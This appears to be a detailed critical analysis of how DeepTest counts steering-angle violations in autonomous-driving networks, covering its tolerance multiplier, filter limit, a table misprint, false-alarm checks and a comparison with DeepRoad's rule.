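For the invented network with an RMSE of 3 degrees, the first row covers misses of 3 to 4.2 degrees and the last covers misses of more than 9.5 degrees. Most violations from simple transformations are in the first row, so they would fall within a slightly wider band. Nearly a third of the fog violations and just over half of those from guided search fall outside even the widest band DeepTest tried.

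The filter probably causes part of this contrast, because the settings it discards are the most likely to produce very large misses. Rain, fog and guided search are exempt, so their largest misses stay in the count. The filter can't explain the whole contrast, though, because the count for rain still falls almost a hundredfold. Tian and colleagues do not publish the unfiltered counts for simple transformations that would show how much the filter matters.

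### The filter limit

The filter limit ε has its own large effect on the simple transformations. These are the published counts at five values of λ:

| λ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 18,520 | 23,391 | 24,952 | 29,649 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 1,741 | 2,414 | 2,627 | 3,376 |
| 4 | 501 | 642 | 965 | 1,064 | 4,884 (misprint) |
| 5 | 95 | 171 | 330 | 382 | 641 |
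| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 23 |

At λ = 5, loosening the filter from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the count nearly sevenfold, from 95 to 641. At λ = 1, the same change nearly doubles it. The looser filter allows settings that raise the average error more, and these produce more of the large errors that still count at a high λ.

At λ = 5, the overall total changes little with ε, from 6,104 violations with the strictest filter to 6,650 with the loosest, because 6,009 of them come from rain, fog and guided search. The choice of ε still matters for judging how the networks handle blur or rotation.

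The count of 4,884 at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05 is impossible. Raising λ widens the band, so every violation at λ = 4 is also a violation at λ = 3, where the table lists only 3,376. The next cell, the fog count at λ = 4, is also 4,884, so someone probably copied the fog count into the wrong column.

The neighboring cells give a rough range for the correct count at λ = 4 and ε = 0.05. Loosening the filter from ε = 0.04 to 0.05 adds 749 violations at λ = 3 and 259 at λ = 5, so it must add a number between those two at λ = 4. With 1,064 violations at ε = 0.04, the correct count is between 1,323 and 1,813.

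The misprint does not affect the published total, which comes from a different row and column. It appears in both preprint versions of the paper and in the lead author's doctoral thesis, *Detect and Repair Errors for DNN-based Software* (Tian, 2021), which also keeps the swapped rain and fog figures in the text.

### Most of the total is Rambo in fog

For λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03, Tian and colleagues also break the violations down by network:

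| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | – | 43 |
| Rotation | – | 13 | – | 13 |
| Scale | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| Shear | – | – | 23 | 23 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | – | 56 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
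| Total | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

Rambo's fog tests account for 4,112 of the 6,339 violations, or 65 percent. Overall, Rambo has more than three quarters of the violations, even though it finished second in the Udacity challenge, ahead of the other two models. Epoch finished sixth and has 6 percent of the violations, but it also has the widest tolerance band.

Rambo accounts for 92 percent of the fog violations and Chauffeur for 88 percent of the rain violations, so each weather column mostly reflects a single network. The rain count falls sharply at higher λ while the fog count does not, but this may be due to differences between Chauffeur and Rambo as much as between rain and fog.

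Rambo must also account for most of the fog violations at λ = 10, although the paper doesn't break that count down by model. Chauffeur and Epoch together have 336 fog violations at λ = 5 and can't have more at λ = 10, so at least 2,465 of the 2,801 violations at λ = 10 are Rambo's. This means that at least 60 percent of Rambo's fog violations at λ = 5 have squared errors more than ten times Rambo's average.

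Tian and colleagues note that some networks are more prone to errors under some transformations, but they don't explain why. One possible cause is that fog lowers the contrast of a scene and so shrinks the frame-to-frame differences that Rambo takes as input. Training data from only sunny drives may not include differences this small.

Another possibility is that the team added the fog to the difference between frames, as ARiSE-Lab's code does with most simple transformations. Rambo would then have received an input that no foggy road would produce. The missing fog script would show whether this happened, and so how to interpret about two thirds of the published error total.

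The dashes in the table, which fill eight of the 21 cells for simple transformations, are also hard to interpret. A dash could mean that the network performed well, or that it did so badly on the transformed images that the filter discarded every setting. Tian and colleagues say that Chauffeur and Epoch "do not show any such cases" for shear, but the paper does not say which settings passed the filter for which network.

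### Counts without denominators

Tian and colleagues don't report how many images they tested to get these counts, so readers can't calculate a violation rate. They give image numbers only for their experiments on neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of images activates. Those experiments used 70,000 images with simple transformations, and guided search produced another 254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. They don't give the number of rain or fog images in the paper, and Tian doesn't add it in the thesis.

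Without knowing how many foggy and rainy images the team tested, a reader can't tell whether 4,448 violations in fog and 741 in rain mean that fog is harder or only that there were more foggy images. Comparing DeepTest's totals with another tool's has the same problem, since a tester can raise any count by making more images.

The table still gives upper bounds on the violation rates. Every violation at λ = 1 is an image that some network processed, so the number of tests is at least the count in that row. At λ = 5, the violation rate is therefore at most 1.4 percent for simple transformations, 12 percent for rain, 49 percent for fog and 71 percent for guided search.

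For guided search a more exact estimate is possible. ARiSE-Lab's code for Chauffeur's search starts from 100 seed images, as the coverage experiment did, so the error counts probably cover the same images. If they do, the rates at λ = 5 are:

| Network | Images from guided search | Violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 254 | 89 | 35% |
| Epoch | 221 | 65 | 29% |
| Rambo | 864 | 666 | 77% |
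| All three | 1,339 | 820 | 61% |

Rambo's error count is ten times Epoch's, but its rate is less than three times as high because the search produced almost four times as many images for Rambo. Guided search as a whole has the smallest count in the λ = 1 row, but 1,148 violations among 1,339 images would be a rate of 86 percent.

A high rate need not mean that guided search is good at finding faults. Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* that the search aims to activate more neurons and does not guarantee valid images. A tester may learn little about whether the network steers correctly from an image that could never occur on a road. They were promoting a rival method, which combines only transformations they had judged valid for each seed image, but the objection still holds because guided search applies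 transformations on top of one another, and some images may become unrecognizable.

The number of foggy images is more of a guess. Rambo's 4,112 violations require at least 4,112 foggy images, so Tian and colleagues can't have made just one from each of the 1,000 seed images in the coverage experiment. They may have used a whole recording, such as Udacity's test set, which has 5,614 images by Ul Haq and colleagues' count. If they made one foggy copy of each, the violation rate at λ = 5 would be 73 percent for Rambo, 3.6 percent for Chauffeur and 2.4 percent for Epoch. But they used a different recording, HMB_3, to make the foggy images for a later experiment on retraining Epoch, and they may have used it here too.

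For simple transformations, the filter changes the number of images counted as well as the number of violations. If all three networks processed all 70,000 images, they made 210,000 predictions, and 330 violations would be 0.16 percent of them. The filter removed an unknown number of images, so the rate among the rest is between 0.16 and 1.4 percent. Violations may have risen from 95 to 641 at looser filter limits partly because more images were counted.

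The paper also doesn't report the number of violations on the unaltered images, which would serve as a control. Suppose a network's errors on those images followed a bell curve centered on zero. About 32 percent of the images would then violate Equation 2 at λ = 1, 2.5 percent at λ = 5, and 0.16 percent at λ = 10. On that assumption, images altered by simple transformations would violate the equation no more often at λ = 5 than unaltered images would.

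The comparison assumes that steering errors follow a bell curve, which real errors may not, and that Equation 2 used a true MSE. If the team used the paper's printed values, which are probably RMSEs, the band is about four times as wide and unaltered images would almost never fail. The team could easily have run the rule on the seed images to show readers how many violations to expect without any transformation.

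### Why 5?

Tian and colleagues give no reason for choosing λ = 5. They introduce the results at λ = 5 and ε = 0.03 with the words "For example", and use the same values for the breakdown by network and their manual check for false positives. Tian does not explain the choice in the thesis either.

The manual check can't justify choosing λ = 5, because it covers only one setting. To show that 5 balances false alarms against missed faults better than 3 or 8, the team would have had to count false alarms at several values of λ and estimate how many real faults the test misses at each. Estimating missed faults is difficult because it requires examining images that the test accepted.

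DeepTest's total error count changes proportionally less with the multiplier λ than its count for simple transformations, such as blur and brightness changes. The total is 7,718 at λ = 4 and 5,528 at λ = 6, both within 22 percent of the total at λ = 5. The count for simple transformations is 965 at λ = 4, almost three times the 330 at λ = 5, and it falls to 185 at λ = 6.

The paper's main claim, that DeepTest found thousands of erroneous behaviors, is true at every λ in the table. But at λ = 10 it depends on the count for Rambo in fog, because the other counts add up to at most 999.

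## Is it fair to set the band by the network's own error?

Setting the band by a network's own error is reasonable for testing whether fog or blur makes that network steer worse than usual. It is a poor way to compare networks or judge whether one steers safely, because a less accurate network gets a wider band.

### The case for scaling by error

A tester can apply the rule without knowing much about driving. To choose a limit in degrees, the tester would have to work out how far a car can safely deviate at a given speed on a given road, but Equation 2 uses only the labels and the network's predictions. The multiplier λ has no unit, so the count is the same in degrees or radians, which is useful when the dataset's unit is in doubt.

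Someone still has to choose λ. *Search-based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (2026) grades deviations as minor, small, moderate or large and counts only moderate and large ones as violations. It recommends that domain experts set such thresholds, with stricter ones where safety is at stake. Choosing between λ = 2 and λ = 10 also requires judgment about driving, and the choice is harder because λ has no unit. A driving instructor may be able to judge whether a 10-degree error is acceptable, but probably not whether five times the mean squared error is.

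Error scaling also allows for noisy labels. Suppose a driver's recorded angles typically deviate from the ideal angle by 2 degrees. A network that always predicted the ideal angle would have an RMSE of 2 degrees against those labels, and a fixed limit of 1 degree would fail it on most frames. Under DeepTest's rule, the noise also raises MSE_orig, so at λ = 5 the limit is about 4.5 degrees and the network nearly always passes.

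The remaining argument is about whether the fog caused the error. If a network misses by 5 degrees in sunshine and by 5 degrees in fog, the fog has not increased its error. A narrow fixed limit would still count the foggy image as a violation, while a limit that allows for the network's usual error is more likely to accept it.

Later tools that monitor a network while it drives also set their limits from its normal behavior. *MarMot* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) compares a network's steering on a camera image with its steering on an altered copy, and raises an alarm when the mismatch exceeds a limit proportional to the largest one seen in the training data. Normal driving is the right comparison for such a monitor because it is meant to detect unusual conditions. Tian and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling their violations erroneous behaviors, many of them potentially fatal.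 That claim requires a standard that doesn't depend on how well the network usually steers.

### A less accurate network gets a wider band

A second invented network has errors exactly three times those of the network in the earlier examples, in both sunshine and fog. Its MSE is 81 instead of 9, so at λ = 5 its half-width is 20.1 degrees instead of 6.7. In fog it misses the four labels by 27, 18, 3 and 21 degrees, where the original missed by 9, 6, 1 and 7. Both networks have two violations, on frames 1 and 4. Multiplying all of a network's errors by the same number never changes its violation count.

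Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the steering is good enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*, make the same point about neural networks that simulate fluid flow. The simulated flow should conserve mass, but on their coarse grid even the reference data did not conserve it exactly by their measure. They therefore checked only whether the network did more than 50 percent worse than the reference on that measure. The network passed, but they call the check a "non-regression guard" that does not establish that mass is conserved. Similarly, a pass under Equation 2 means only that the squared error is within λ times the network's usual level, which may already be too high.

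DeepTest's results at λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03 fit this objection:

| Network | Published MSE | Half-width compared with Rambo's | Violations, simple transformations | Violations, rain, fog and guided search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 1.00 | 49 | 4,805 | 4,854 |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 1.10 | 152 | 940 | 1,092 |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 1.41 | 129 | 264 | 393 |

The most accurate network has the most violations and the least accurate has the fewest, but this does not prove that the bands are responsible. With only three networks, this order would come up by chance one time in six. The networks also differ in design, and most of Rambo's violations come from fog. On simple transformations, Rambo has the fewest violations despite its having the narrowest band.

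The published counts also show that the width of the band explains only part of the gap. Epoch's limit on the squared error at λ = 5 is 0.50, the same as Rambo's at λ = 10. With that limit, Rambo still has at least 2,465 fog violations, more than six times Epoch's total. This assumes that the team put the published values into Equation 2 as MSEs. If they squared the values first, Epoch's band at λ = 5 would match Rambo's at λ = 20, which is outside the range they tried.

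### How many unaltered frames would fail?

Some unaltered frames can fail Equation 2 too, but the share that fails is always below 1/λ. For example, if λ is 5 and a fifth of the frames had squared errors above five times the average, those errors alone would add up to more than the total for all the frames, which is impossible because no squared error is negative.

The actual share depends on how the errors are distributed. The table shows the limit and two example distributions, both centered on zero. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and more very large errors than a bell curve with the same RMSE.

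| λ | Limit for any network | Bell curve | Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 32% | 24% |
| 2 | 50% | 16% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.16% | 1.1% |

At λ = 10 the two examples differ by a factor of seven, so it matters which is closer to how real errors are distributed. Real errors may not follow either. When Ayerdi and colleagues recorded the scores of several monitors in normal driving, some of the distributions did not fit any known formula.

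These shares don't depend on the size of the errors, so an excellent network and a terrible one fail equally often on unaltered frames if their errors have the same distribution apart from scale. A tester could give λ a clearer meaning by choosing what share of unaltered frames may fail and setting λ to match. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) takes this approach for a monitor called SelfOracle, which learns to reconstruct camera images from normal driving. The method fits a curve to the reconstruction errors and picks the threshold that should give a chosen rate of false alarms. For DeepTest, letting 1 percent of unaltered frames fail would require a λ of about 6.6 if the errors followed a bell curve and about 10.6 if they followed a Laplace distribution. With thousands of labeled frames, the tester could find the limit by sorting the squared errors instead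 of fitting a curve.

Tian and colleagues do not say they subtracted failures on unaltered frames from their counts, although ARiSE-Lab's code saves both Chauffeur's prediction and the label for each seed image.

The seed images behind the violations had an average squared error of 0.035, which limits how much this omission could matter. The strictest limit at λ = 5 is Rambo's, which is 0.25 if the published values are MSEs. By the same argument about averages, at most 14 percent of those seed images (0.035 divided by 0.25) could have failed before the team altered them. But the paper does not give the λ used for the 0.035 figure. At λ = 1, up to 70 percent could have failed, which would be a serious problem.

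Reporting the overlap between ordinary failures and metamorphic violations would settle the question. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems* (2025) does this for software that locates people's joints in pictures. It reports, at several thresholds, how many images fail an ordinary accuracy test before any change, how many only violate the metamorphic relation, and how many do both. On the four invented frames with λ at 1, fog produces violations on frames 1, 2 and 4. Frame 4 had already failed without fog, so only two of the three violations are new.

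Allowing for each network's baseline error can change which network looks better. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) tests networks that identify objects in photographs. One of its scores subtracts each network's error rate on clean pictures from its error rate on corrupted ones. By that score, ResNet is less robust than AlexNet, although ResNet is newer and makes fewer mistakes overall.

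### The filter removes the most harmful transformations

The argument about averages also applies to DeepTest's filter. If a batch of altered images passes Equation 3, its MSE is at most MSE_orig + ε. The share of the batch that can violate Equation 2 is therefore at most:

(MSE_orig + ε) / (λ × MSE_orig) = (1 + ε / MSE_orig) / λ

For Chauffeur, with an MSE of 0.06, a filter limit of 0.03 and λ at 5, this is 1.5 divided by 5, or 30 percent. Suppose one blur setting made Chauffeur fail on half the images. Each failure has a squared error above 0.30, so the batch's MSE would be above 0.15. That is at least 0.09 more than on the original images, three times what the filter allows. DeepTest would discard the whole batch and report no violations from it.

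A network that could not steer at all in blurred images might therefore have no blur violations, while one whose steering changed only slightly with blur would have some.

The filter limit is also the same for every network, whatever its usual error, so an ε of 0.03 allows Rambo's MSE to rise by 60 percent but Epoch's by only 30 percent. Rambo, the more accurate network, may therefore be tested on harsher transformations as well as against a narrower band, which makes its low count on simple transformations more impressive.

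All these figures depend on the published values being MSEs. If Chauffeur's 0.06 is instead an RMSE, and the team squared it before using it in both equations, the formula gives a maximum share of violations above 100 percent, so the filter would set no limit on that share.

### Straight roads and sharp bends

DeepTest uses one average error for a whole set of frames, which a few sharp turns can dominate. Cars mostly drive straight, and *Deep Steering* (2017), which uses the Udacity recordings, notes that the wheel angle is close to zero on straight roads. *Incorporating Orientations into End-to-end Driving Model for Steering Control* (2021) describes the same imbalance in driving data generally and notes that MSE is especially sensitive to outliers.

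*End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) reports on a different set of recordings, in which more than 90 percent of the steering-wheel angles are within 10 degrees of straight but the standard deviation is 21 degrees. If the angles average about zero, the mean squared angle is about 441 squared degrees. The nearly straight frames contribute at most 100 of that, so less than a tenth of the frames account for more than three quarters of the total. A network that always steered straight ahead would then have an RMSE of about 21 degrees, and even at λ = 1 its predictions would satisfy Equation 2 on more than 90 percent of the unaltered frames.

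A network that does steer can have the same problem. Suppose its steering angle is off by 1 degree on 95 frames of straight road and by 15 degrees on five frames of sharp bends. Its MSE is 12.2, so at λ = 5 the half-width is 7.8 degrees, compared with 2.2 degrees if the bends were left out. On a straight road, fog could increase the error from 1 degree to 7 without causing a violation. On the bends, the error exceeds the half-width even on the original images.

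Equation 2 sets the same band for straight roads and bends, although the same error may matter more on one than on the other. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, suggest that a small discrepancy matters less when the driver is already turning the wheel a long way. They tested an error measure based on this idea. It counts the frames where the prediction misses the label by more than a fixed percentage of the label, so its tolerance is narrow on a straight road and wide on a bend.

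They trained 45 steering networks and had them drive through simulated towns. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between MSE on images from a forward-facing camera and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39. For the proportional measure, it was 0.64. The proportional measure also identified the best driver in 10 of 12 comparisons, while MSE did so in 6. In one pair of networks with similar average errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. The brief, large errors that caused such crashes had little effect on the average.

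These results weaken the case for setting the band by MSE_orig, since it is a poor guide to how well a network drives. But DeepTest could not use the proportional tolerance as it stands. Codevilla and colleagues set it at 10 percent of the driver's angle, and a network that completed 96 percent of its trips in one town still exceeded it on 89 percent of frames. On a perfectly straight road the tolerance is zero, so any error exceeds it. The proportional tolerance works for ranking networks, but a tester who wanted to flag individual images would have to add a minimum width.

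### Retraining moves the band

A band based on the network's error also changes when the network improves. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to images from the HMB_3 recording and retrained Epoch on its original training data plus a random 66 percent of the altered images. They tested the original and retrained versions of Epoch on the other 34 percent, and on the same scenes without fog or rain.

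| Test images | MSE before retraining | MSE after retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.10 | 0.09 | 10% |
| Fog | 0.18 | 0.10 | 44% |
| Rain | 0.13 | 0.07 | 46% |

If these values are MSEs and the team recalculated the band, Epoch's limit on the squared error at λ = 5 would fall from 0.50 to 0.45. A foggy image with a squared error of 0.47 would pass before retraining and fail afterwards, even if the prediction stayed the same.

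A larger improvement on unaltered images could make a better network look worse. Suppose retraining lowers the invented network's MSE from 9 to 4 and leaves its predictions in fog unchanged. Its limit at λ = 5 falls from 45 to 20. The squared errors in fog are still 81, 36, 1 and 49, but the number of violations rises from two to three.

Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing average errors, which requires no threshold. Epoch's error was 0.08 higher in fog than on unaltered images before retraining, and 0.01 higher afterwards. The retrained version had a lower error in rain than on unaltered images. The gains may be smaller on a new road, because the team randomly split the images from a single drive into training and test sets. Neighboring video frames are nearly identical, so the retrained version had probably trained on rainy and foggy scenes very similar to those in the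 test.

A test can also pass or fail a network on its average error, with the same limit however accurate the network is. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) accepts a network's result on a simulated drive if its mean absolute error is below 0.1, which the paper equates to 2.5 degrees. But an average over a drive does not identify the images on which the network failed, and DeepTest's purpose was to find such images.

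To count violations before and after retraining, a tester could calculate the band once, from the old network, and use it for both versions. The invented network would then have two violations in fog each time, which is correct because its steering in fog has not changed.

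## How many of the reported errors are real?

Tian and colleagues judged 130 (about 2 percent) of DeepTest's 6,339 reported errors to be false alarms. They inspected the images by hand, at one tolerance setting, and checked only whether the steering was safe. A violation can also come from an image that would not occur on a real road, which they did not check for.

### The authors' own check

For this check, Tian and colleagues went through the violations at λ = 5 and a filter limit of 0.03. They marked an image as a false positive if they thought the network's steering angle was safe despite breaking Equation 2. Dividing their false positives by the violation counts gives these rates:

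| Network | Simple transformations | Guided search | Rain | Fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 5 of 152 (3%) | 3 of 89 (3%) | 12 of 650 (2%) | 6 of 201 (3%) | 26 of 1,092 (2%) |
| Epoch | 14 of 129 (11%) | 0 of 65 | 0 of 64 | 0 of 135 | 14 of 393 (4%) |
| Rambo | 8 of 49 (16%) | 43 of 666 (6%) | 11 of 27 (41%) | 28 of 4,112 (0.7%) | 90 of 4,854 (2%) |
| All three | 27 of 330 (8%) | 46 of 820 (6%) | 23 of 741 (3%) | 34 of 4,448 (0.8%) | 130 of 6,339 (2%) |

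The overall rate is low mainly because of Rambo in fog. Without those 4,112 images, the rate is 102 of 2,227, or 4.6 percent.

Simple transformations have the highest false positive rate, likely for two reasons. The seed label may not fit an image that has been shifted or rotated. One of the false positives that Tian and colleagues print is an image shifted by 50 pixels along each axis. Many of the violations are also near misses, since 145 of the 330 would pass at λ = 6. The paper doesn't break down the false positives by transformation or size of error, so we can't tell which reason matters more.

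Tian and colleagues call the check "subjective and approximate" and report that they all reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives. They don't explain what made an angle safe or how often they disagreed before reaching agreement. They used no outside judges, and they knew that DeepTest, their own tool, had flagged every image. At ten seconds per image, 6,339 images would take one person almost 18 hours, so they probably judged most of them quickly.

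### Why 2 percent does not justify λ = 5

The 2 percent includes only false alarms, because nobody examined the images that DeepTest accepted. A wider tolerance band could lower that figure but make DeepTest miss more real errors.

If the authors' judgments are right, 6,209 of the violations reported at λ = 5 are real errors. Only 3,464 images are still violations at λ = 10, so at least 2,745 of the real errors, or 44 percent, would be missed. The false-alarm rate at λ = 10 would be below 4 percent even if all 130 false positives remained, and zero if none did, so a tester who looked only at false alarms could defend λ = 10 as easily as λ = 5.

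The same problem arises when λ is lowered. Going from 5 to 4 adds 1,379 violations, and Tian and colleagues did not judge any of them. λ = 5 is too lenient if nearly all of these are real errors, but it may be about right if most are harmless.

To choose between values of λ, the team could have drawn a few hundred images from each range of error size, including images DeepTest accepted, and had people judge them without knowing which it had flagged. There were plenty to sample, since 33,351 images are violations at λ = 1 but not at λ = 5.

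### Violating images and their originals

Tian and colleagues' second piece of evidence that the violations are real is that the MSE is 0.41 for the violating images but 0.035 for their seed images. The difference is statistically significant under a Wilcoxon test, which compares two sets of numbers without assuming a bell curve.

Much of this gap comes from selecting images with large errors. With the published MSEs, even the strictest limit at λ = 5, which is Rambo's, is a squared error of 0.25. The violating images therefore had to average more than 0.25, which is already seven times 0.035. (If the 0.41 comes from a lower λ, the guaranteed minimum is lower.)

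A gap would appear even if the transformation did no harm on average. The four invented frames have squared errors of 1, 9, 1 and 25. Suppose that blurring the images only moves these errors around:

| Frame | Squared error on seed image | Squared error when blurred | Result at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | Violation |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | Accepted |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | Accepted |
| 4 | 25 | 1 | Accepted |

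The MSE is 9 on both the clear and the blurred images, so on average the network steers equally well on both. But in the one pair that violates the rule, the squared error rises from 1 on the original image to 25 on the blurred one. Someone who looked only at that pair would conclude that blur had badly damaged the steering.

The effect is also large in bigger samples. Suppose a network's errors follow the same bell curve before and after a change, and an image's two errors are unrelated. At λ = 5, the violating images would have an MSE 6.8 times MSE_orig, while their seed images' MSE would equal MSE_orig. Tian and colleagues report a ratio of 11.7. Their significance test doesn't rule out this effect, because it compares the same two groups, one of which the team selected for its large errors.

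A fair comparison uses all the altered images, not just the violations. DeepTest's retraining experiment includes such a comparison for Epoch. If its published errors are RMSEs, as seems likely, Epoch's mean squared error before retraining was 3.2 times as large in fog as on unaltered images, and 1.7 times as large in rain. The synthetic weather made Epoch steer worse, but by much less than a factor of 11.7. Tian and colleagues give no such figures for blur, brightness or the other simple transformations, which the 0.41 appears to describe.

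### A bad network or a bad picture?

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog and rain look artificial, so a violation may result from an unrealistic image rather than a fault in the network. They also point to the strips along the edge of a shifted image, which a camera would not record, and note that real rain wets the lens or windshield and blurs the view.

Tian and colleagues partly concede this. They write that their rain and fog pictures "may not be exactly reproducible in reality", because real weather depends on things like the sun's position and the size and angle of the raindrops. They expected better image processing to narrow the gap.

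DeepTest's manual check doesn't answer the objection, because it counts dangerous steering as a real error even when the fog in the picture is impossible. DeepTest did not mark 4,084 of Rambo's fog violations as false, but all of them could be dangerous reactions to fog that Rambo would never encounter on a road.

Using crude pictures can reasonably be defended, though. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the machine's either. By that standard, fake rain is a fair test as long as a person can still see where the road goes. The researchers tested about 2,000 people on eight kinds of image change and used the results to set limits for image-recognition software. A similar experiment for steering would have to measure how people steer when they see the altered images. The results could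 replace DeepTest's filter, which uses the network's own errors to estimate whether a change has gone too far.

DeepRoad's pictures look better, but the evidence that they are realistic is also thin. Zhang and colleagues print some of their snowy and rainy images near real ones from YouTube and let readers compare them, which they admit is "less objective". They decided against an automatic quality score, citing research that found it a poor guide for comparing image generators. DeepRoad also has a module that rejects images too unlike the training data. At one threshold, it rejected all the real rainy images, 85 percent of the real snowy ones and 21 percent of the sunny ones. The team tested this module only on real photographs, so the results provide no evidence about the synthetic images.

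### Later studies with outside judges

Images from more recent generators score well when people rate their realism. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a set of edited driving scenes, five people rated 250 synthetic images and 75 real ones without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, 91 percent of the synthetic images had median scores of at least 4 for both realism and physical plausibility, though the real images scored somewhat higher. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026), 100 participants gave simulated lane images an average rating of 3.89 and real ones 3.98.

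Synthetic images may differ from real ones in ways that human judges don't notice, and some of the failures could come from those differences. The same lane study trained one network on real images and another on simulated ones, then tested both on images of real roads from three datasets. The network trained on simulated images scored 5 to 7 points lower on a 100-point accuracy measure.

A realistic altered image can also have a different correct answer from the original. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, recruited 220 people to label images from five test generators. The images showed digits or everyday objects, not roads. For photographs of house numbers, people could read most of the altered digits, but on average only 38 percent of the readable ones still showed the original digit. For one generator, people could read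 90 percent of the images, but only 9 percent of those still showed the original digit. A network marked wrong on the other readable images may have read them correctly. Similarly, if an altered road image looked realistic but the road now bent the other way, correct steering would count as a violation.

In two studies, people judged whether altered driving images still showed the same scene. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DILLEMA*, used a language model and an image generator to change details such as the weather in scenes from a driving simulator. Five paid workers judged each image, and the team kept only answers that at least four of them agreed on. The changes preserved the road in 98.9 percent of the images and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6 percent (11 of 13).

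*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) also asked people to compare the road before and after an edit. Its 35 participants saw 108 image pairs, half of which an automatic checker had rejected, and reached a two-thirds majority on 87. The checker had accepted 51 of those 87, and participants judged that 48 of the 51 showed the same road. The checker had also wrongly rejected 16 pairs. The researchers left out changes that might alter the correct steering, such as snow, because a slippery road may call for a different angle. DeepRoad's snow test assumes that the angle stays the same.

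This study also partly supports DeepRoad's objection. It compared three ways of editing images, and the one that participants rated least realistic led to the most driving failures in a simulator. The researchers suggest that the lack of realism may have caused the failures. But that method's images were also the least like the training data, so the failures could equally reflect a real weakness in unfamiliar conditions.

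If bad images cause failures, they should be more common among the failures than among all the generated images. Baresi and colleagues seem to have found this with photographs of everyday objects. People judged that 99.7 percent of the images in a random sample still matched their labels, but only 82.7 percent in a sample that a network had misclassified. But these figures are hard to reconcile. The network misclassified 53 percent of all the generated images, so if 17.3 percent of those no longer matched their labels, the same must be true of at least 9 percent of all the images, not 0.3 percent as in the random sample. The team used a different type of question for each sample, which may explain the discrepancy.

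The closest thing to a repeat of DeepTest's manual check comes from Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AutoMT*, who showed 118 pairs of driving clips to 15 licensed drivers. The drivers judged whether a network's speed or steering was reasonable after an edit such as an added pedestrian or a change of weather. Unlike Tian and colleagues, the team included cases that their tool had accepted:

| | Drivers saw a problem | Drivers saw no problem |
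|---|---|---|
| Tool reported a violation | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Tool reported no violation | 19.0% | 36.9% |

About a third of the tool's alarms were false by the drivers' judgment (14.8 out of 44.1), compared with 2 percent in DeepTest's check. The tool also missed 39 percent of the cases in which the drivers saw a problem (19.0 out of 48.3). In one false alarm, the network broke a rule that cars should slow down in snow, but the drivers thought it was fine to keep the same speed.

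These rates can't be applied directly to DeepTest, because many of AutoMT's rules concern speed and its tolerance works differently. The drivers also saw only clips that had passed automatic checks, which more than half of the generated clips failed. Even so, they rated the realism of the clips they saw at only 3.61 out of 5 on average.

The drivers also often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on whether the driving was reasonable was 0.25, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. If licensed drivers differ that much over moving clips, DeepTest's own unanimous verdict on thousands of still images is weak evidence that other people would have agreed.

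## How does DeepRoad's rule differ, and how do its counts change with the bound?

DeepRoad counts an altered image as a violation when the alteration changes the network's prediction by more than a fixed bound in degrees. The rule does not use the driver's angle or the network's usual error. Raising the bound from 10 to 40 degrees lowers the total count from 23,453 to 16,256, but one network, Autumn, accounts for most of both totals. Without Autumn, the count falls from 6,539 to 738.

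### The formula

Zhang and colleagues call a violation an inconsistent behavior and count them like this, adding up over every image *i* in the test set:

IB = Σ *f*(|DNN(*i*) − DNN(τ(*i*))| > ε)

The symbols are:

- DNN(*i*) is the network's prediction on the original image.
- τ(*i*) is the same image after the generator has added snow or rain, and DNN(τ(*i*)) is the network's prediction on it.
- ε is the degree bound, set to 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees. DeepTest uses the same letter for its filter limit, which is unrelated.
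- *f* is 1 if the difference exceeds the bound and 0 if it does not.

If a network predicts 4 degrees in sunshine and 12 in snow, the difference is 8, so the image passes at every bound.

DeepRoad's formula has no label, MSE or multiplier. The first version of the paper, by Zhang and colleagues, cites DeepTest where it gives the formula, but takes only the idea of a tolerance from it. The conference version keeps the formula but drops the citation.

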